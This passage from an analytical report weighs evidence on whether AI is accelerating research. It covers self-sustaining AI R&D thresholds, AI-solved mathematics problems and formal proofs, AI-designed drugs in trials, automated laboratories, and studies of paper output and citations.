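Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave no uplift and that the later one gave the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey of its research staff. That is an increase of about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09). Reaching 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold uplift.

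On these numbers, AI progress is not self-sustaining. But the 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. The next table uses the other published estimates of efficiency growth, with the growth of effort held at threefold and c at 6.5.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Required rise in effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
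| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, 2024 study) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, 2026) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses. But that estimate needs a matching figure for the growth of effort, which nobody outside the companies has. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well have more than tripled in the past year.

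The 9% is probably too high as an average, because staff likely overstated their uplift. Uplift also covers only people's work, while research effort includes compute. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a fourfold uplift with constant compute makes research 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% per point.

However, the condition depends on what the latest models add, and an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect that effort is becoming more responsive to ability. In Anthropic's informal polls, reported uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October 2026. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the two models were no more than 4.5 points apart on the ECI. Anthropic has not published the gap between their scores, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

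Even the size of an ECI point is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the threshold with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which they put one point apart, but the gap is 1.8 points in the scores that Epoch AI used in September.

A second way to estimate e avoids surveys. Cunningham and colleagues treat a company's AI workforce as the compute that runs its agents, adjusted for how capable the agents are. Then

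e = γ × share of R&D spending that goes on running agents

where γ measures how far better AI can replace more AI. Estimates based on a 2023 study put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running agents would have to take up about half of all R&D spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. There are no public figures for this share, and the estimates of γ predate today's agents.

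### When spending rises too

Even a clear acceleration in algorithmic efficiency would not show that research had become more productive. Suppose efficiency growth rises from threefold to fourfold a year, while a company's extra staff and compute raise the growth of research effort from threefold to fivefold. The measured return to research, which is efficiency growth per unit of growth in effort, falls from ln 3 / ln 3 = 1 to ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration therefore rises from 15% to 18% per ECI point.

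That lower return might be an illusion, because the formula assumes steady growth. When effort starts growing faster, efficiency growth takes time to catch up. If λ and β are both 1, the true return is always 1. But when effort growth jumps to fivefold a year, efficiency is at first still only tripling each year, so the measured return drops to ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68. Efficiency growth takes about eight months to reach fourfold, which brings the measured return up to 0.86, and the return then keeps rising towards 1. An observer who measured it in the first year would wrongly conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

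Companies are now expanding agent use so quickly that its growth is unlikely to be steady. Cunningham and colleagues defend the assumption of steady growth for the past, when algorithmic progress was fairly smooth, but do not expect it to hold if self-improvement takes off. They list measuring the return without this assumption as future work.

Spending on compute also accounts for much of the steady rise in the ECI. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the calibration implies that it adds 6.5 × ln 4.5 ≈ 10 points a year. A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds another 7. The total of 17 is more than the 14 that Epoch AI observes, so at least one of these values is too high. But if the compute figure is even roughly right, a slowdown in chip purchases could slow AI progress even while researchers were finding better methods faster than before.

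### What forecasters expected

In August 2025 METR published a small pilot study of whether growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would speed up. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2029, effective compute would start growing as much in one year as it now does in three. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, put it at 8%.

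About 15 months later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is halfway from no speed-up to the pilot's threshold of a factor of three. The top of METR's range, 3, would meet that threshold. The two figures are roughly comparable because the ECI has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a doubling in the ECI's pace implies a doubling in the growth rate of effective compute. But METR's estimate covers only one company over about a year, and it is based on benchmark scores instead of measured compute and efficiency.

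The finding surprised close followers of the field. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Six weeks before the review came out, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The later estimates are higher partly because they include unreleased models, so the increase does not show that progress sped up within those weeks.

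It is too early to say whether the pilot's forecasters were too cautious. Events with an 8% or 20% chance sometimes happen, and the forecasts ran to 2029. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how reliable its forecasters are. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

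## Mathematics and software, where results can be checked quickly

METR's estimate for Anthropic relies largely on evidence that outsiders cannot see. The record in mathematics is more public, because mathematicians listed open problems long before language models existed and anyone can see when somebody solves one.

Computers can also check the answers. A mathematician or an AI model first formalises the proof, which means rewriting it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Software then checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. The check takes hours at most for all but the longest proofs.

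### The count of resolved problems

The best evidence of a speed-up is a count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. AI, or people who relied heavily on it, solved 32 of the 100 most discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were solved in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

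The old average was therefore below one a year. The new pace of 64 a year is at least 70 times that average and 16 times the old record. Year-to-year luck can't plausibly explain an increase this large.

The change was also abrupt. In January the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of a contest problem (Alberto, *The Month AI Conquered Math*, 2026). In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, the first prominent open problem that AI solved on its own. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). In November Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge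 Riemann Proof* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organisations behind Lean as having "full confidence" in the result.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This count does not support the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, even though a computer can search for them quickly and a single one disproves a general claim.

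### Other lists and related problems

Ranking problems by mentions could exaggerate the jump. Papers stop discussing a problem as open once somebody solves it, so a ranking based on recent papers would miss many problems solved in the 1990s. But even if the list missed nine out of ten older solutions, the new pace would still be about seven times the old one.

A different ranking also shows a large jump. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared pairs of problems and judged which mattered more. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 90 of these problems were in that top 500. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reports special cases for another 27%. If the 63% also holds for the 90, this one release contained full solutions to about 11% of the list.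 The two rankings share many famous problems, so they are not independent.

A count of solved problems is much weaker evidence when the problems aren't ranked. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems. The site reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Many concern entries in an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some are valid proofs of problems that were stated incorrectly.

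Solutions also come in clusters. A week after AI disproved Erdős's conjecture, people adapted the proof to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. OpenAI's release includes a result that depends on two others that are also new in the release. It concerns whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions. The 32 solutions therefore probably represent fewer than 32 separate advances. If they came in groups of four, there would be eight advances in six months, or 16 a year. That is still four times the old record, which counted every problem separately.

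The number of mathematicians can't have changed much in six months, so output per mathematician has clearly departed from its earlier trend. A measure of research productivity also has to include computing power. Leech and colleagues put the cost of each October result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to solve 372, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. A mathematician on $100,000 a year earns $11,000 in about six weeks, and few settle a long-standing problem that quickly.

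This leaves out the cost of training the model, and the most famous problems took far more computing. *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on these problems.

### A shrinking stock of problems

The new pace on djbinder's list cannot last, because only 68 of the 100 problems remain. At 64 a year, they would run out in about 13 months.

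The number of problems solved every six months would fall even if AI kept solving the same share of those left. If it solved 32% of the remaining problems every six months, the next three half-years would bring 22, 15 and 10 solutions. A lower count in 2027 would be poor evidence that AI had stalled. Dividing the number of solutions by the number of problems still open corrects for the shorter list, but not for the remaining problems being harder.

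The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that AI is using up good open problems as if they were a non-renewable resource. Inventing more problems may not help. Anybody can ask for some distant digit of pi, for example, but the answer would teach mathematicians nothing. A good problem is hard enough to require new ideas and close enough to existing knowledge for somebody to find them.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians formed new conjectures while struggling with earlier ones, so a machine that goes straight to the answer may slow the supply of new ones. Some researchers have also stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers to keep AI companies from collecting them, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026).

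There are reasons to expect more than a brief burst. The method that disproved Erdős's conjecture led to further results within a week. OpenAI's model also failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, but it used only about three hours of computing for each solution it found, so longer attempts or better models may solve more. How many more is hard to estimate because OpenAI has not published which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. As with Cunningham and Shetty's apples, the pace depends on whether each new model brings new problems within reach as fast as earlier models solved the old ones.

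### How long large projects take

Formalising a known proof or rewriting an existing program doesn't require a new discovery, but teams can measure its cycle time fairly cleanly because the goal is clear from the start and software can test whether they have reached it. The human figures for comparison are much less reliable than the AI ones.

| Project | With AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
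| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Several years, as an expectation |
| Formal classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | None for the whole proof |
| Security proofs for 123 software libraries | One project, announced in October 2026 | 20 person-years for a different program, the seL4 kernel |
| Rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs | 11 days, one supervising engineer | None for the same rewrite |

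In 1995, Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole-number solutions to a family of equations. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic expected formalising the proof to take several years, based on mathematicians' descriptions of the project.

That expectation is plausible. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, once the computer has all the necessary concepts. At a week per page, Wiles's 129-page proof would take one person nearly three years. It is also far denser than a textbook and relies on a lot of mathematics that nobody had formalised.

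The 11 days cover only the run that succeeded. Anthropic had tried several times before, and those attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding routine code. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) adds that the agents adapted files from a project at Imperial College London, which had already published an 86-page plan. Counting from the first attempt would give a longer time, though probably still far less than several years.

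Anthropic repeated the project in November with 1,000 agents and finished in 28.7 hours, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report. The measures of improvement disagree:

- Elapsed time fell by a factor of nine.
- The agents' output, measured in tokens, fell to a third of the original six billion.
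- Total agent running time probably rose. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours add up to 28,700 hours, while the "dozens" of agents in the first run would have needed to number 109 to reach that total in 11 days.

Most of the speedup therefore came from running more agents at once. The second team also had a head start, because Anthropic gave it 59 intermediate statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first run.

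One intermediate statement, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, delayed the whole proof. An agent had put the chance of completing it at under 1%. The lead agent eventually assigned about 750 others to it, and they split it into 2,418 smaller tasks. They finished 18 minutes before the whole proof passed its check. Adding agents can speed up a slow step in mathematics if they can divide the work like this.

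The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a written proof of about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), from the start-up Axiom Math, describes how dozens of agents directed by the company's staff formalised the proof in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. At van Doorn's rate of a week per page, the work would have taken more than 300 person-years. That figure gives only a sense of scale, because nobody has tested the rate on anything so large and a big team would have shared much of the work.

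The comparison for the software libraries is the weakest, although experts did spend 20 person-years proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports narrower results. For one library, Claude proved that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, so multiplying 123 by 20 person-years would greatly overstate the saving. A fair test would have Claude and a human team prove the same properties of the same library.

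Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. An engineer converting 500 lines a day would need about four years, and one converting 100 lines a day would need 21. Both rates are guesses, but even at the faster rate, the job would have taken more than 100 times as long. This was a task where the old program shows what the new one should do.

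### Checking and understanding the results

The engineer supervising the Bun rewrite could not have read all of it, because that would have meant reading about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day, for 11 days. When code is written this fast, automatic tests have to replace most human review, so mistakes the tests miss can get through.

Lean checks proofs far more strictly, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. People still have to compare the two, which is easy for a famous conjecture and harder for an obscure one. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems in OpenAI's release, but as of 10 October they had found no outside confirmation that the statements matched. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean can also have bugs, and according to Mereja, one briefly caused it to accept a false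 disproof of a well-known conjecture in summer 2026.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that Alpöge, in a footnote about the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out, warned that his own summary "might make zero sense". OpenAI's 372 results took about 1,100 hours of computing, at three hours each. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of the 722 papers, understanding them all would take 60 person-years.

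Some mathematicians consider that reading to be the real work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. By that standard, the count of solved problems measures an intermediate step, and mathematics has sped up much less than the count suggests.

### From proofs to products

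In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects some to become useful once mathematicians understand the ideas and apply them elsewhere. If so, the slow work of understanding those ideas will delay the economic benefit, unless AI takes over that work too.

Even results about computing can be far from practical. Much of the computation in running AI models is multiplying large tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and columns, or a billion if n is 1,000. The October release included a method whose number of steps grows only as n^2.25, but according to a summary quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), there is no known case where it is faster in practice.

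This is because such methods often have a large constant factor. If the new method takes K × n^2.25 steps, it is faster than a method that takes n^3 steps only when n exceeds K^(4/3). If K were a million, for example, n would have to exceed 100 million.

A proof also has no market price, so national accounts would value it at cost, as they do most other research. Its benefits would appear in GDP only if somebody used the theorem to make a better product or cut costs, which may take decades or never happen.

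The ability to prove theorems may have commercial value sooner than the theorems themselves. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* describes doubleAI, a start-up that solved a 38-year-old problem about paths through networks and days later launched its first product, a model that writes more efficient code for graphics processors. Software improvements can also reach users directly, though they don't necessarily increase sales. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude helped rewrite one service in a faster programming language, and that the new version started about 26 times faster.

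Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, calls mathematics the canary in the coal mine, an early sign of what AI will do to science as a whole. Defector's essay is more doubtful about fields that depend on experiments. A proof checker can't determine which of two consistent physical theories describes the world.

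## Laboratory science, medicines, papers and patents

Software can check a proof in hours, but the only way to learn whether a medicine works is to give it to patients and wait. Medicine is therefore a good place to see whether faster research reaches fields that depend on physical tests. It also produces public records, because a company needs a regulator's permission before it tests a drug in people and again before it sells one.

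### The stages of a new medicine

A drug company usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and looks for a molecule that acts on it. If the molecule does well in cells and animals, the company applies to test it in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the trials that follow. Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. The FDA then reviews the results.

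Suppose discovery takes four years, trials take seven and review takes one. Halving the discovery stage cuts the total from 12 years to 10, which makes the process only 1.2 times as fast. A drug begun after the change would reach patients ten years later. Projects already in discovery would also benefit, but trials and review would still take eight years, so no extra drug could arrive sooner than that.

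Applications for a first trial in people would show the change much sooner. Suppose the industry starts 100 projects a year, each spends four years in discovery, and none fail, so 400 are in discovery at any time. If the pace doubles, those 400 projects finish within two years, and applications rise from 100 to 200 a year. After two years, applications fall back to 100 a year unless companies also start more projects. If companies use the time they save to keep 400 projects going, they start 200 a year and applications stay at 200.

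Actual timelines are longer. Alex Zhavoronkov, founder of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, says getting from discovery to development typically takes about four and a half years (City News Service, *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?*, 2026). *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, puts the median length of clinical development in 2025 at 10 years. Halving the first stage would save 2.25 years out of 14.5, or about 15%. Adding a separate year for review barely changes that share.

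The clinical stage has recently become longer. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts it at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The last increase would cancel about half of the time a company saves by halving the length of discovery. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. A ten-year programme that ended in 2025 began around 2015, so these figures don't measure the effect of today's AI.

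AI might also shorten trials, for example by finding suitable patients. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* describes a randomised test in which research staff used a language model to check whether patients qualified for cancer trials. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 76.5%, but the time per chart barely fell, from 37.8 to 37.4 minutes.

### How quickly AI finds a candidate

Insilico reports that the 22 drug candidates it nominated between 2021 and 2024 took 12 to 18 months each on average, against the 2.5 to 4 years it attributes to traditional methods. AI is not the only difference between its projects and traditional ones. Zhavoronkov told City News Service that working in China saves about two years because of the country's talent and research infrastructure, and that adding AI can bring the total down to nine to 12 months. By his figures, the two together make discovery 4.5 to 6 times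 as fast, with AI accounting for a factor of only 2.5 to 3.3 and working in China for the rest.

The result also depends on which start and end points are used. Insilico's best-known drug, rentosertib, treats a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped find both its target and its molecule, and the company had a candidate after about 18 months. The first trial in people began about 30 months after the target was identified, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. That is still quick, since *AI in Drug Discovery* puts the usual time from target to Phase I at three to six years.

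Measuring from a company's founding gives a very different result. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference analysis of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies, which found a median of 6.5 years from founding to Phase I. That period includes the time companies spent raising money and building their AI systems, so it overstates how long their next drug should take to reach Phase I.

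Rentosertib also shows that discovery can be a small part of a drug's total development time. It entered Phase I in 2022, and recruitment for Phase III began in September 2026. The main results are due around the end of October 2029, so approval is very unlikely before 2030. Even if everything goes well, the drug will have spent about eight years in trials and review after 18 months of discovery.

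### Success in trials

Speed matters less if the extra drug candidates fail. Heffernan collects success rates for AI-designed drugs from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews* and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, along with industry averages. *Redefining drug discovery* gives the size of BCG's sample, and Roland (2026) gives IQVIA's results in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*.

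| Analysis | Drugs covered | Phase I success | Phase II success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | All drugs | 52% | 29% |
| BCG, 2024 | 24 that finished Phase I by the end of 2023 | 80–90% | About 40% |
| IQVIA, 2026 | AI-enabled drugs at small companies, latest three years | 75% | Same as at similar companies without AI |
| *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 129 that entered trials by March 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% |
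| Oliver Wyman | 46 in Phase II, about half still running | Not given | 45% |

The analyses agree that AI-designed drugs do better than average in Phase I but disagree about Phase II, where most drugs fail. Across the industry, a drug entering its first trial has a 15% chance of getting through both phases, calculated by multiplying the two success rates. For AI-designed drugs, the chance is about 35% on BCG's figures. It is 15% on those from *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, so the advantage from Phase I disappears by the end of Phase II.

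The Phase II rates are based on very few drugs. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* notes a caution from the data firm PitchBook that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The 19.5% figure may be too low if it counts unfinished trials as failures. In the conference analysis of 117 drugs, only eight had completed Phase II.

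AI-discovered molecules do well in Phase I and no better than average in Phase II, which might reflect a cautious choice of targets more than better molecules. Phase I mainly tests safety, and a molecule aimed at a familiar target is less likely to cause unexpected safety problems. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes in BCG's analysis came from the companies themselves, which also use the label "AI-discovered" in different ways.

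Roland argues reasonably that the gain is real. If AI only helped weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, but at small companies they don't. With a 75% pass rate in Phase I and the industry's 29% in Phase II, 22% of drugs would pass both, about 1.4 times the usual share. However, IQVIA's sample is small, and success rates across the whole industry did not change.

Early signs that a drug works can also fade, and finding molecules faster does not shorten the time needed to learn whether those signs last. Recursion, another AI drug company, tested REC-994 as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. IntuitionLabs reports that lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Over a longer period, the company could not distinguish the drug's effects from the natural course of the disease, and it ended the programme in May 2025.

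*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026), Primack and Rychlewski trace much of the problem to cell data that are too sparse or messy to learn from. That fits Scannell's argument that the main bottleneck is predicting what will happen in patients.

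Whether any AI-designed drug has reached the market depends on what counts as AI-designed. In September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib for a cancer of the bile duct. Relay Therapeutics discovered it using a platform that combines machine learning with laboratory work. AIAIAI.FYI nevertheless reports that no AI-discovered drug had full approval as of October, and that the closest was zasocitinib, which is due an FDA decision in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is also disputed, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

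### Drugs entering trials

If discovery speeds up, the number of drugs entering their first trial should rise within a few years, but it had not risen by 2025. The IQVIA Institute reports small declines in trial starts between 2024 and 2025 in most areas of medicine, in line with the global trend in Phase I. The wider pipeline, which includes drugs still in the laboratory, also shrank by 3.9% in a year to 22,940 products, according to PR Times' *Citeline Releases Japanese Version of 'Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026'* (2026).

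These totals could easily hide a boom in AI-designed drugs, which are still less than 1% of the whole pipeline. One tracker cited by IntuitionLabs counted more than 173 in clinical development in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. That sevenfold growth is doubtful, because a different count already had 67 such drugs in trials in 2023. Starting from 67, the increase is about 2.6-fold, and some of it may come from companies applying the AI label more freely.

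It is also too early to see the effect of the newest models. Rentosertib took about a year to go from candidate to first trial, so a candidate chosen in late 2026 would typically enter Phase I in late 2027 or later.

If the number of first trials jumps, higher spending will be an obvious explanation. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery came to $46 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But funding does not guarantee drug candidates. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and had not yet tested a drug in people by the middle of the year.

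### What "faster" means in an automated laboratory

An automated laboratory combines robots that run experiments with software that chooses the next one. It can save time by running more experiments per day or by needing fewer in total. Suppose a chemist runs 10 experiments a day and needs 200 to find a good catalyst, which takes 20 days. If an automated laboratory runs 100 a day and needs 50, because its software learns from each result, it finishes in half a day. That is 40 times as fast, with a factor of 10 from the robots and a factor of 4 from the software.

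Researchers often report the software's contribution as an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by a reference method / experiments needed by the software

The choice of reference method can greatly change this number, even though the automated laboratory does the same work in each comparison. Picking experiments at random might take 600 attempts, which would make the factor 12. A more experienced chemist might need 100, which would make it 2.

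A factor based on experiments also leaves out the time needed to set up the robots. If that takes 60 days, the chemist in the example finishes three projects before the automated laboratory finishes one, and the laboratory pulls ahead only on the fourth. Some waiting is also unavoidable. If cells need three days to grow, each answer takes three days, even if robots run a thousand cultures side by side.

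Outsiders may also dispute what a laboratory says it has found. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and disputed that any of them were new.

### The disowned materials paper

For about six months, one paper seemed to show how much AI could speed up laboratory research. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He claimed to have followed about a thousand materials scientists at a large company before and after they got an AI tool that proposed new materials. The main reported result was a 44% increase in the number of materials they discovered, according to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a physicist's forum post.

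The paper also reported more patent filings and lower job satisfaction. It attracted a lot of attention. According to the news report *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*, the MIT economist David Autor had said he was "floored" by it.

In January 2025, a computer scientist who knew materials science questioned parts of the research, according to *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Autor and his colleague Daron Acemoglu then took their concerns to MIT, which conducted a confidential review. That May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT stepped in because the paper was already shaping public debate, although no journal had reviewed it, according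 to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*.

MIT did not disclose what the review found, citing student privacy laws, so the public does not know what was wrong with the data. The episode removes what had looked like the best measurement of how much AI helps materials scientists, but it is not evidence that AI fails to help them.

Outsiders could do little to check the paper because it never named the company. Patent filings are public, so anyone who knew the name could have looked for the reported jump. The number of materials discovered and the staff's answers about job satisfaction would still have been in private records, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep secret. One solution is an independent review of confidential data, like METR's at Anthropic.

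### More papers per author

Scientific papers are much easier to check because they are public. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from three large repositories, covering January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that authors post before a journal has accepted them.

Few authors say whether they use language models, so the team had to infer who did. It took abstracts written before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. It counted an author as an adopter from their first later abstract that resembled the GPT-3.5 rewrites. The team then compared the number of papers that adopters posted before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

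| Repository | Main fields | Increase in papers after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% |

Much of the gain probably comes from easier writing. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, up to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If AI had mainly improved experiments, the gain would not obviously depend on an author's first language.

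But faster writing can hardly explain all of the increase. If AI halved writing time and changed nothing else, writing would need to have taken up 53% of the work for output to rise by 36%. AI may have helped with other tasks, such as coding, or authors may have put less work into each paper.

The method may also exaggerate the effect. An author who posts ten papers in a year gives the detector ten chances to flag one, so authors are more likely to count as adopters when they are unusually productive. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim their results prove cause and effect. Their data also end before the arrival of reasoning models and research agents, so the effect could now be quite different.

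### Why cheap writing weakens the count

The number of papers used to be a rough guide to the number of discoveries, partly because writing took so much effort. Suppose a researcher gets four results a year, but only two are important enough to justify a month of writing. If AI cuts the writing to a week, all four may be worth publishing. The number of papers would then double with no increase in results, and the extra papers would be the less important ones.

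Good writing has also become a worse guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of preprints' writing by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

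Publication is only a rough measure of quality, and papers from 2024 had little time to get through review. Still, the result suggests that editors can no longer use polished prose to decide which papers deserve a closer look. They have to read more papers more carefully, which makes review the bottleneck.

### Citations and the spread of topics

Citations are supposed to correct for quality, because researchers tend to cite work they find useful. The largest study of AI and citations is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, which *Nature* later accepted. It covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and several eras of AI, including methods much older than chatbots. Scientists who use AI in their research publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations,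 or about 1.6 times as many per paper.

These ratios compare different people, so they do not show how much AI would help any one of them. Ambitious scientists at rich institutions may adopt AI sooner and would probably publish more anyway. When Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors with their own earlier records, they found gains of 36% to 60%, far below the 202% that a ratio of 3.02 implies. The two studies define AI use differently, but the gap suggests that much of the threefold difference comes from which scientists use AI.

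Total citations can also rise without any new discovery. If everyone writes 40% more papers and reference lists stay the same length, total citations rise by 40% too.

Hao and colleagues also find that AI-assisted research covers a narrower range of topics, because it moves towards areas with plenty of data, and that it leads to less follow-on work. They infer that AI tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones. If so, results could come faster in a few fields while scientists as a whole explored less.

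*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) offers more favourable evidence, finding that papers using AI are on average more novel and more cited, especially when researchers adapt the AI to their field instead of importing it unchanged. Both findings can be true, because one concerns individual papers and the other the whole collection. Papers that each combine ideas in an unusual way could still all be about the same subject, such as proteins.

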